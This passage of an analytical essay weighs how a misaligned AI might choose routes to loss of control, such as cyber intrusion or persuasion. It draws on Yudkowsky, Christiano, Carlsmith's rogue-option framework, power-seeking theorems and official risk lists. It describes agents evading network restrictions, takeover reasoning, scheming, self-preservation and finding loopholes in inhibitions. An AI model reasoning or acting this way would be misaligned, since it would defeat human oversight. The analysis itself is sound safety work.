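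Chess also has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Tic-tac-toe is simpler still, so even a perfect player cannot beat a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that even a program playing tic-tac-toe runs on a computer in the real world. If it could pay a bystander to interfere with its opponent, it would have options outside the rules. An analyst who says that an agent is confined to one domain has to know that it cannot act outside that domain. The agents that got around OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026 show that assuming an agent is confined can be a mistake.

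### A minimum level of success, but no route

Instrumental efficiency sets a minimum on how well an agent will do, much as an attack tree sets a maximum on what an attack will cost, but it sets no maximum on the agent's success. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that we cannot easily put a low upper limit on an agent's success if it can use solutions we might not even recognise. In its example, people in the 11th century who want to cool a house could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a good solution, because they would not know the facts that make it work.

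An agent can surprise people without being more capable than they are. It might look for solutions where people seldom look and still be worse at planning overall, so unexpected behaviour is poor evidence that an agent is efficient. *Strong uncontainability* points out that no agent can surprise us this way in every domain, because tic-tac-toe leaves no room for it.

We can also rule out particular plans more easily than whole routes. Cyber intrusion includes a huge number of possible plans, and an agent that chose this route would use the best one it could find. Suppose, for illustration, that the best persuasion plan we can think of is worth 5 to the agent, and the best intrusion plan we can think of is worth 3. Even if both figures are right, they are only minimums for the two routes, and intrusion might be worth 8 because of a plan that only the agent knows about. We can reject the intrusion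 plan worth 3, but to reject intrusion altogether we would need some reason to think that no unknown intrusion plan is better for the agent than persuasion.

This is a serious problem for ranking routes, because the analyst has only a minimum value for each route, and two minimums do not show which true value is larger. The ranking becomes more reliable when people have searched thoroughly for plans of each kind and the agent is unlikely to know much that they do not. Even then, an efficient agent would use the best route, so the order of the others would matter only after somebody had blocked that one.

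### The lower-bound argument and the question of which systems come first

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in 2022 that we can predict a catastrophe without predicting how it will happen. His argument has roughly this form:

1. There is at least one way to overpower humanity that we can describe and that a sufficiently capable agent could carry out.
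2. A misaligned agent will become that capable and will have some means of affecting the outside world.
3. Overpowering humanity would serve its goals.
4. The agent will do at least as well as the best strategy we can describe.
5. It will therefore overpower humanity, in the way we described or in a better one.

Yudkowsky's usual example is advanced nanotechnology. He uses it to set a minimum for what the agent could do, so he can be right even if a real agent would do something else. If the example were physically impossible, the first premise would lose its support until somebody described another method that worked. Many people find nanotechnology far-fetched, but that is an objection only if they have reason to think that this and every other proposed method would fail.

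The chess comparison often makes the conclusion seem more certain than it is. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* says that we don't know exactly how a superintelligence would defeat us, just as we couldn't predict a grandmaster's exact moves. But we expect the grandmaster to win because chess gives the better player many chances to use their skill. At tic-tac-toe, the grandmaster would only draw. The comparison cannot show that a conflict with an AI would be more like chess than tic-tac-toe, so the argument still needs the first premise to show that.

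*AI could defeat all of us combined*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, supports a similar conclusion with less demanding assumptions. Even if AI systems were only about as capable as people, they could come to outnumber us and have more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. This argument doesn't require nanotechnology or an agent that finds the best possible strategy. Unlike the argument about a single superintelligence, though, it requires a great many AI systems to work together.

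Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that if somebody were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, the result would be much as Yudkowsky describes. But he thinks this is very unlikely to be how events unfold:

1. AI abilities grow gradually, so systems slightly less capable than the one Yudkowsky imagines will exist first.
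2. Developers keep training AI to do impressive things, so these earlier systems will show much of what they can do.
3. The earlier systems will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or greatly advance human research and development.
4. By the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, it will therefore face a very different world, if people are still in control at all.

The second premise is a reply to stories in which an AI hides its abilities until it is ready to attack. Christiano argues that training strongly selects against systems that fail to do impressive work. This is a good reason to expect visible progress in skills that developers train and measure, but a weaker one for skills they never test. It also does not guarantee that developers will see a system's motivation. Christiano says that a capable system with almost any motivation might perform well in training to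 preserve its influence over the world.

Christiano's reply leaves the logic of the lower-bound argument intact. He agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm. He also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup", and complains that people tend to replace this possibility with more boring stories. The "more boring ways" he describes himself could still kill everyone, and are boring only compared with nanotechnology.

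The disagreement is mainly about the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument, particularly how abruptly an agent will become that capable. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky strongly expects sharp gains in capability, partly because of an analogy with primate evolution. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies the analogy poorly and is far too confident. Developers can train AI continuously as its intelligence increases, and Christiano sees no reason to expect a sudden leap from low to high intelligence. He also expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, and to get better at this gradually.

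The practical difference may be smaller than the argument suggests. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and he sees a real chance that this will take only months. Gradual progress can still be too fast for people to respond to. Weaker systems help only if they appear early enough for people to learn from them or use them to strengthen defences.

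The incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026 fit the gradual picture well, since agents far from able to overpower humanity got into other people's systems first. This isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, because he also expected weaker systems to come before the most dangerous ones, and small incidents cannot rule out a large jump later.

The order in which AI gains abilities also affects which routes are available. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky expects any AI capable of decisive feats of engineering to be very good at manipulating people as well. Christiano replies that AI could become superhuman at research before persuasion, or the other way round. He thinks research is much more likely to come first if that is what developers want, because they will train AI mainly for it, give it suitable tools and have many systems work on it together. He also expects, though only very weakly,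 that AI's comparative advantage will lie in research rather than manipulation, because research is so unlike anything that shaped human minds. If he is right, the first dangerous agents might be brilliant at engineering but only ordinary at persuasion, and a ranking based on an agent that is superhuman at everything would be wrong for them.

If dangerous agents arrived abruptly, any ranking of known routes would be less useful, because the agents could soon find methods that nobody had thought of. A gradual arrival would help the analyst, since the first dangerous agents would probably use methods that people could at least recognise, though these agents would also be the least likely to be efficient.

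### How efficient the agent has to be

In the discussion under Arbital's article, a defender of the concept admits that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". That is, people often assume a perfect planner when a competent one would do. To rule out an obviously wasteful plan, we need only assume that the agent will notice an alternative that a person would think of within five minutes. The lower-bound argument requires only that the agent find some method that works, even if a better one exists. Predicting which route an agent will choose first requires a much stronger assumption, because even a small mistake by the agent could change its choice.

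Another commenter argues that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change much when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. The commenter prefers to start by assuming something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. That seems a sensible starting point for ranking routes too, although a graduate would think of far fewer plans than a security expert.

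The discussion also includes an attempted proof that any superintelligence must be efficient. If people could predict an error in its estimates, the superintelligence could predict it too, since it would be better than people at predicting its own errors, and it would then correct it. The proof is valid, but its assumptions contain most of the conclusion. It also covers only beliefs. An agent may know that its planning has a weakness and still find that correcting it isn't worth the effort, as with the chess engine and its fortresses.

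Arbital acknowledges that no instrumentally efficient agent is known outside very limited domains. Large companies are a useful test because some people already call them superintelligences. A company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. Investors who think a share is too cheap can buy it and push up the price, but they usually cannot profit from correcting a strategy they think is bad, so the mistake can last for years.

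Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that companies do best at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would probably have played the board game Go only slightly better than the best Go player on its staff, and would have lost to the world champion. Kasparov won a chess game against a large team of people from around the world. The article argues that company strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies often plan worse than their own chief executives.

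Arbital uses these examples to show that companies are not superintelligences by its definition. The examples also show that an organisation can be very powerful without being efficient. An AI system made up of many agents might have similar trouble combining their work into one good strategy. Arbital expects a paperclip maximiser to avoid this, because it could run perfectly coordinated copies of itself, think much faster than people and improve its own algorithms. These are reasonable guesses about a very advanced system, but much less safe as assumptions about the first system able to cause a serious loss of control.

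Knowing which route actually takes the least effort may not be enough to predict what such a system will choose. It might overlook a good plan, misjudge a plan's chances of success, or keep to methods that worked during training. The analyst has to estimate how much effort and risk the agent would expect each route to involve.

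## What an agent would count as cheap and reliable

We can't judge a route by its effort and risk without knowing how much the agent minds them. An agent with little to lose may accept a plan that usually fails, while one that is already doing well may turn down a plan that would probably work. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a framework for asking when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning try to gain or keep power in ways its developers did not intend. The framework takes such differences between agents into account, which helps explain why two agents might rank the same routes differently.

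Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk often move too quickly from the claim that power would be useful to an agent (instrumental convergence) to the claim that the agent will try to get it. He includes his own 2021 report on power-seeking AI in this criticism. For incentives to matter, the agent first has to be able to make plans, stick to them, and think of a rogue plan. It also has to care about results far enough ahead for the power to be of use. Extra computing power might help an agent with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes, the agent may not have time to steal any.

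### The employee and the $10 million

An agent that meets these conditions still has to prefer its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. Carlsmith's example is an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system and stealing about $10 million. Seven things affect her decision:

- The chance of success is how likely she thinks the theft is to work. She puts it at about 50%.
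- The pay-out is what she gets if she succeeds, including the circumstances in which she has to use it. She would have the money, but would be living in another country under a false name.
- The path is what she has to do to get the pay-out, which includes lying and stealing.
- Ambition is how much she values the pay-out.
- Inhibition is how strongly she dislikes what she would have to do along the path.
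- Failure aversion is how strongly she wants to avoid trying and failing. She might not mind much if she couldn't get into the system and nobody noticed, but it would be far worse if the police caught her.
- Satisfaction is how much she values her best non-rogue option, which is to carry on with her job.

For an AI system, words such as "ambition" and "inhibition" describe how its planning weighs outcomes and actions. They don't imply that it has feelings. Its satisfaction depends on everything it could achieve without going rogue, including any influence it could gain lawfully.

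A security consultant could estimate how long the theft would take and how likely it was to work, but couldn't predict from this alone whether the employee would try it. She might be happy in her job or think stealing is wrong. The consultant could also misjudge what she would gain. In an earlier version of the framework, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith imagines somebody who wants to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could take it over only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Such a person might have no moral objection to nuclear weapons and still see no point in ruling a wasteland. An AI system that needed help from AI systems with different goals would also have to share whatever it gained.

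### How a ranking can reverse

Carlsmith does not give a formula, but a plain expected-value reading of the framework is:

value of the rogue option = p(A − I) − (1 − p)F

Here p is the chance of success, A is ambition, I is inhibition and F is failure aversion. The agent goes rogue if the result is greater than S, its satisfaction with the best non-rogue option. All the quantities except p are utilities on a single scale.

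This reading is closest to the 2024 version, in which Carlsmith assumed that the agent reasons roughly in terms of expected value and counted inhibition only in cases where the attempt succeeds. In 2025 he assumed less. The agent must consider how likely each result is and give more weight to the likelier ones, but its preferences need not be fully consistent. The formula has no separate term for effort. Carlsmith admits that a plan can be unattractive because it sounds like "a lot of work", and that this isn't quite an inhibition. An analyst could include effort in I to rank routes by it.

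Suppose the employee has two ways to steal the same money, plan X and plan Y. She objects less to plan X, but plan Y is more reliable. The numbers are invented, and A is 100 for both plans.

| Plan | Chance of success (p) | Inhibition (I) | Value if F = 10 | Value if F = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Y | 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

When F is 10, plan X is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 10 = 35 and plan Y is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30, so she prefers X. When F is 60, X's value falls to 10 but Y's falls only to 20, because Y fails less often, so she prefers Y, even though neither plan has become easier or more likely to work. The two plans are equally good when F is about 27.

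The employee would have to lie whether or not the theft succeeded, so the formula should arguably subtract I in both cases. The order would still reverse, because the values would be 25 for X and 18 for Y at the lower failure aversion, and 0 for X and 8 for Y at the higher one.

Whether a stronger aversion to failure (F) stops her from stealing depends on her satisfaction (S). If S is 25, she uses plan X when F is 10 but stays honest when F is 60. If S is only 15, raising F to 60 makes her switch to plan Y. A company that made the consequences of failure worse could therefore prevent a theft or merely cause a more careful one, much as metal detectors may have led some hijackers to take hostages in other ways. Carlsmith is wary of threatening AI systems this way, for both ethical and practical reasons.

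An analyst can safely rank two plans if one is at least as good as the other in every respect. If plan Y is more likely to succeed than plan X, and its steps, its results if it succeeds and its consequences if it fails are no worse, any agent that prefers success to failure would choose Y. Most real choices trade reliability against something else, so the analyst has to know something about the agent's values to rank the options.

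How much an agent values a plan may depend on the alternatives. Carlsmith mentions that somebody might reject an option because choosing it over another would be greedy, but might accept the same option if the alternative were worse. An agent like this would have no fixed score for each route, so the analyst would also need to know which other routes it was considering.

### When taking over would be easy

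Much of the older literature on AI risk avoids these complications by imagining an extremely powerful agent. In 2014, Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which a superintelligent agent could take over the world very easily and in a great many ways.

Most of the terms in the formula then drop out. If success is almost certain, p is close to 1 and (1 − p)F is close to 0. If the agent has many paths to choose from, it can probably find one that it doesn't mind taking, so I is also close to 0. The agent then only has to compare A with S, and it will take over if it values having taken over even slightly more than its best alternative.

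Ease and variety affect an agent's decision to seek power in different ways. An agent with only one path to power might refuse to take it, even if sure to succeed, because the path required something it was strongly inhibited from doing. With many paths, it could look for one that its inhibitions didn't cover. An agent with a firm rule against lying, for example, might find a way to mislead people that didn't count as lying by its own definition. Carlsmith expects ease and variety to go together usually, but he thinks that developers with good control over an agent's inhibitions might be able to block most of the paths by making it averse to lying, manipulation, hacking and taking over.

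Bostrom's example of an AI system that takes over the world to be sure it has made a single paperclip shows how little ambition an agent would need. In the 2024 version, Carlsmith suggests that the silliness of this example shows how little Bostrom imagines the AI would have to give up to take over. He contrasts the AI with somebody who wants to make one paperclip and also spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world required a month away from home, this person could easily prefer to stay, make the paperclip and be slightly less sure that it exists.

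It is uncertain whether any AI system will have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have one if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he, like Christiano, expects slightly weaker systems to exist by then. Developers could use them to improve computer security and monitor the new agent, and rival companies might have agents nearly as capable. These defences could fail if the other systems were also misaligned. Several agents might work together to take power, or each might stop obeying people for its own reasons.

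For weaker agents, all the terms matter again. An AI system that might fail to escape its developer's control would have to consider the chance of failure, just as a person thinking of robbing a local shop would. This makes it harder to predict whether a weaker agent will try for power, but it may make its choice of route easier to predict. A weaker agent might have only one or two routes worth trying, whereas a very powerful agent might have 20 that are all nearly certain to work and that it doesn't mind using, so a tiny difference in value could decide between them.

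### Ranking options without knowing the goals

The example specified the employee's preferences, but nobody can look up a misaligned agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew almost nothing about its goals.

Tarsney describes the agent's situation as a decision tree, which follows events forward in time, unlike an attack tree. At some points the agent makes a choice, at others chance determines what happens, and every branch ends in an outcome. A strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. We can describe any position in the tree by the lotteries still available to the agent.

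The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and always maximises expected utility. Tarsney represents our ignorance of its goals by supposing that its utilities come from a random process. This can be any process that does not favour any outcome over another, does not rule out any pattern of utilities, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes.

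A convergent goal is a ranking of positions that predicts what such a random agent will choose. It is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. The prediction must hold for every random process that meets the conditions.

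Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and compares four ways of making this exact:

| Notion of power | When position P gives more power than position Q | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | P offers every lottery that Q offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | P extends the range of lotteries at Q in every direction | Absolute |
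| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we swap the labels on some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we swap the labels on some outcomes | Strict |

With inclusion, the agent's favourite lottery at Q is also available at P, so P is never worse and may be better. With interiority, P always lets the agent shift a little more probability towards an outcome it prefers, so P is better for any agent that has a preference. The permuted notions concern only the number of lotteries an agent can choose from, regardless of which outcomes they involve. They let us compare more positions, but permuted inclusion no longer makes an agent more likely to choose P.

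These results support some familiar claims about instrumental convergence. An agent that no longer exists has no choices left, so if it could have achieved the same result by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers it at least as many lotteries. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may extend an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

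In practice, most choices close off some options while opening others, so neither position includes the other. Tarsney proves that no other notion of power can fill all the gaps. In a small version of the example he uses for this, there are three possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two powers:

- With the power to remove, it can rule out one outcome, and the other two then have a 50% chance each.
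- With the power to boost, it can give one outcome a 60% chance, and the other two then have a 20% chance each.

Suppose the agent is easy to please, and gives two of the three outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. Removing the bad outcome guarantees a utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives an expected utility of only 0.8, so the agent should remove the bad one. If the agent is hard to please, it gives only one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. Removing a bad outcome then gives an expected utility of 0.5, while boosting the good one gives 0.6, so the agent should boost the good one.

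A complete ranking would have to place one power at least as high as the other. But a random process could almost always produce easy-to-please agents, or almost always hard-to-please ones, and still meet all of Tarsney's conditions. Whichever power the ranking favoured, one of these processes would produce mostly agents that choose the other. So no convergent goal, whether or not we call it power, can rank every pair of options.

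The same problem could arise with routes to loss of control. One route might protect an agent from the outcome it most wants to avoid, such as deletion, while another might make its favourite outcome more likely. We can't say which route gives the agent more power in a sense that predicts its choice without knowing something about how it values those outcomes.

The exception is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but a position close to it is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of reaching such a position would probably be tempted, unless the attempt had very large downsides or the agent could expect to do very well anyway. If powerful agents instead have to live alongside many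 others, as even the most powerful people do now, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

This agrees well with Carlsmith's account, in which the incentives also become much simpler when takeover is easy. But neither result ranks the routes. If cyber intrusion and persuasion would both lead to nearly absolute power, the attraction of that power gives an agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

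### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Other philosophers doubt we can predict even this much. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what would be rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most of them would be foolish to spend their lives trying to become one, because it would take more effort than they were willing to make and would probably fail. Carlsmith makes much the same point by considering how the agent would get there and how likely it is to succeed.

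Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. We have no reason to expect any possible world to suit Sia better than another, and learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest. Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone. If Sia commits herself to a plan for a whole series of decisions, the same is true of any two plans.

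When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An uncertain act's value is an average over many possible worlds, so it tends to be closer to the middle than the value of a certain act, which depends on only one world and is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. The effect can be quite small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts.

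Gallow finds two other biases. Sia will often prefer to keep her present desires, because she could otherwise make choices she would now dislike. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sia is also more likely to make choices that leave her with more choices later. If she is offered a prize each day for many days and can take just one, only one plan takes today's prize and all the others begin by waiting.

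Gallow gives an example in which a bias toward having more choices later, which may sound like a bias toward power, leads Sia to risk her life. She can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Plans for seeking power also tend to be less predictable, which biases Sia against them. When a reader asked which bias would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea.

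The assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated is a weak point in this argument. An agent that liked a world with a million paperclips would presumably like a world with a million and one almost as much. Money and computing power are useful for so many goals partly because goals usually have this structure. Gallow assumes random desires mainly to see whether Bostrom's conclusion would follow, and considers it fair to object that training an AI system for a task could make it more likely to want to do that task.

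Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about which act she performs as well as what follows from it. In the argument about survival, Tarsney treats being destroyed and surviving without doing anything as leading to the same outcome. If an agent cared which of these happened, survival would no longer offer it everything that destruction did, and the argument from inclusion would fail. This seems to explain much of the disagreement, which is hard to settle in general because some agents might care about such differences and others might not.

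Gallow further objects that power is bound to be useful if we define it as the ability to pursue our ends without giving anything up. Birthday candles would be useful in the same sense if we could have them without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain more power, and that they explain what survival, information and resources have in common.

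### Thorstad's bank robber

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that most people want some money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In Carlsmith's terms, people who would never rob a bank have strong inhibitions, and people who would turn down the chance to rule the world have little ambition. Thorstad argues that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents will want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, not just that they will want some.

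Thorstad's main target is the 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, an agent can shut down, which leads to only one state, or enter one of two rooms, which together offer several. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the best state is more often in a room, so most of the resulting agents avoid shutdown.

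Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the same argument implies that most agents will go there. Developers could then make a dangerous agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might realise that all the states in Dreamland were much the same, but then we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, which also weakens the argument that it will avoid shutdown.

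An analyst listing routes to loss of control could divide cyber intrusion into 50 methods and persuasion into five, but this would not make an agent ten times as likely to choose intrusion, because the counts would depend mostly on how finely the analyst had divided each route.

Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most of the shuffled agents may not be easy to build. Somebody who can help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. An AI system might likewise learn enough about right and wrong from its training to prefer being shut down to disempowering humanity.

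To support this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why with sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do while working on a real task. The agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 show that an AI company can train models to discuss ethics well and still produce agents that break the rules.

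Tarsney replies that both critics have shown that instrumental convergence lacks support, but not that it is false. His argument doesn't depend on the reward functions that Turner and colleagues studied, so it avoids some of Thorstad's objections. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, as most people dislike robbing banks. But Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about the agent's preferences, we would have no reason to think this dislike more likely than an equally strong liking for power. The agent might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

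This is a good reply to Gallow, who also starts from ignorance, but it doesn't really answer Thorstad. Thorstad argues that we do know something about AI agents, because people design and train them. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real agents will be anything like random, and accepts that these agents might have little interest in power or might use it harmlessly.

Tarsney also concedes that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. Suppose several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has lost anything. People and AI agents with different goals would probably have to compete for at least some kinds of power, but Tarsney leaves it to others to work out when.

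He thinks the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious downsides. Carlsmith's framework describes this kind of case. The calculation would require a good reason to expect some goals more than others, and estimates of the downsides and risks the agent would face.

We may not need to know the goals in much detail, though. Given the other numbers, we could predict whether the employee would prefer plan X or plan Y if we knew only whether her failure aversion was above or below about 27. Knowing that she had always been terrified of getting into trouble might be enough to tell us that.

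## Threat lists drawn from expert judgement

Most people who set priorities for AI safety ask experts which dangers deserve attention and list the answers, without trying to estimate an agent's failure aversion or other preferences. Three recent examples are a European code for AI developers, a report by an American think tank, and an international scientific assessment. All three cover loss of control, but none ranks its items.

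### The European Union's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from what such models can do. A Code of Practice gives these companies one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, a company that follows the code must always assess four risks:

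- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the code and combine participants' submissions. According to the Commission, about 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of EU governments. The Commission also planned separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the code. The chairs began work in October 2024 and published the final version in July 2025.

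The list changed during drafting. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The chairs asked readers which other risks to add and what should count as a systemic risk. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of optional risks. Automated research lost its separate entry, but the final definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models.

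The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the criteria for the final list. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off other risks also count. The criteria don't cover how much effort a misaligned agent would need or what it would prefer to do.

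Critics objected to the list for opposite reasons. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, argued that discrimination and invasions of privacy were already happening and could result from widespread use of AI even if the models were not especially capable. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes a similar complaint, though Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), by contrast, describes loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It treats cyber offence as the most concrete of the four risks because researchers can measure it and describe specifically how it could cause harm.

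A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's own systems. This makes the science-fiction objection look much weaker, even if the incident was partly an ordinary security failure. The company's practical objection was better. Developers, especially small ones, cannot easily prove they have taken proper care over a risk if researchers don't agree on how to assess it.

The four entries also separate loss of control from some of the skills an AI could use to bring it about. The entries on cyber offence and manipulation are mainly about AI helping people to attack or mislead others. The entry on loss of control mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but not breaking into computers. A company could therefore test thoroughly whether its model would help a criminal hack a power station, without asking whether the model might use the same skills to escape. The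 code does leave room for the second question, because signatories must also work out the pathways by which each risk could cause harm. At that stage, an analyst could ask which pathways an efficient attacker would choose.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators

A list can also show people what to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), adapts a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to give early warning of an attack. In the report, an "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control. An "indication" is documented evidence that an AI system has behaved that way, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

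Tkeshelashvili and colleagues relied mainly on four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025. The participants came from leading AI companies, safety and security organisations, universities and policy groups. IST also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two exercises in which people acted out an AI crisis. The result was seven indicators:

- Scheming is covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
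- Manipulation is finding and exploiting vulnerable people or situations with weak oversight.
- Deception is systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preserving behaviour is avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition is obtaining outside resources without permission.
- Goal misgeneralisation is competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere, like the agent that ignored the coin.
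- Model and behaviour drift is a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use.

The participants considered large-scale strategic deception one of the most concerning possibilities, but the report gives no votes or scores for comparing it with the others. IST's scale of warning levels rates the situation in the world as a whole, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental failure of control, so a defender cannot use it to decide which indicator matters most.

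The indicators also overlap. A system that lied to its operators about its real aims to avoid being shut down would show scheming, deception and self-preserving behaviour. Three indicators in a single case are one of the signs of Level 4, which IST calls "severe", but the same lie would count as only one or two if IST had divided the behaviours differently. Unauthorised resource acquisition is broader still, covering both cyber intrusion and persuasion, because it includes gaining access to restricted networks and manipulating people into helping. No indicator covers buying computing power with the operators' permission.

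These are reasonable choices for a monitoring system, because a security team can look for unusual network connections or permission requests without knowing why an agent makes them. The choices are much less helpful for predicting which route an agent would take. The strength of the evidence that AI systems have the listed tendencies is a separate question.

### The International AI Safety Report's three groups

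The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest official backing of the three. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts who wrote it, led by Bengio, had full discretion over its content. They brought together the scientific evidence and made no specific policy recommendations.

They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary that loss of control comes under malfunctions, along with false information and faulty computer code. The grouping depends on the cause of the harm, so a bank break-in counts as malicious use if a criminal uses an AI system to do it, but as a malfunction if the system does it against everyone's wishes. Anyone assessing how useful cyber intrusion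 would be to a misaligned agent would have to combine evidence from both groups.

The lists are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs named in the first draft of the European code, including Bengio, are also listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the previous edition of that report, as well as the work of Stix and colleagues on degrees of loss of control. However, the lists do not simply reflect one school of thought, since contributors to the 2026 edition include Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of much of the talk about an alignment crisis.

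### Surveys of scenarios

A survey can show how far experts agree, which a list written by a committee tends to hide. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They had contacted 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

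- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly became powerful enough to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Many AI systems that sought influence gradually gained it, until control suddenly broke down.
- People used AI to pursue goals that were easy to measure, and slowly lost the ability to pursue what they really cared about.
- Developments in AI made a war worse.
- People deliberately misused AI.

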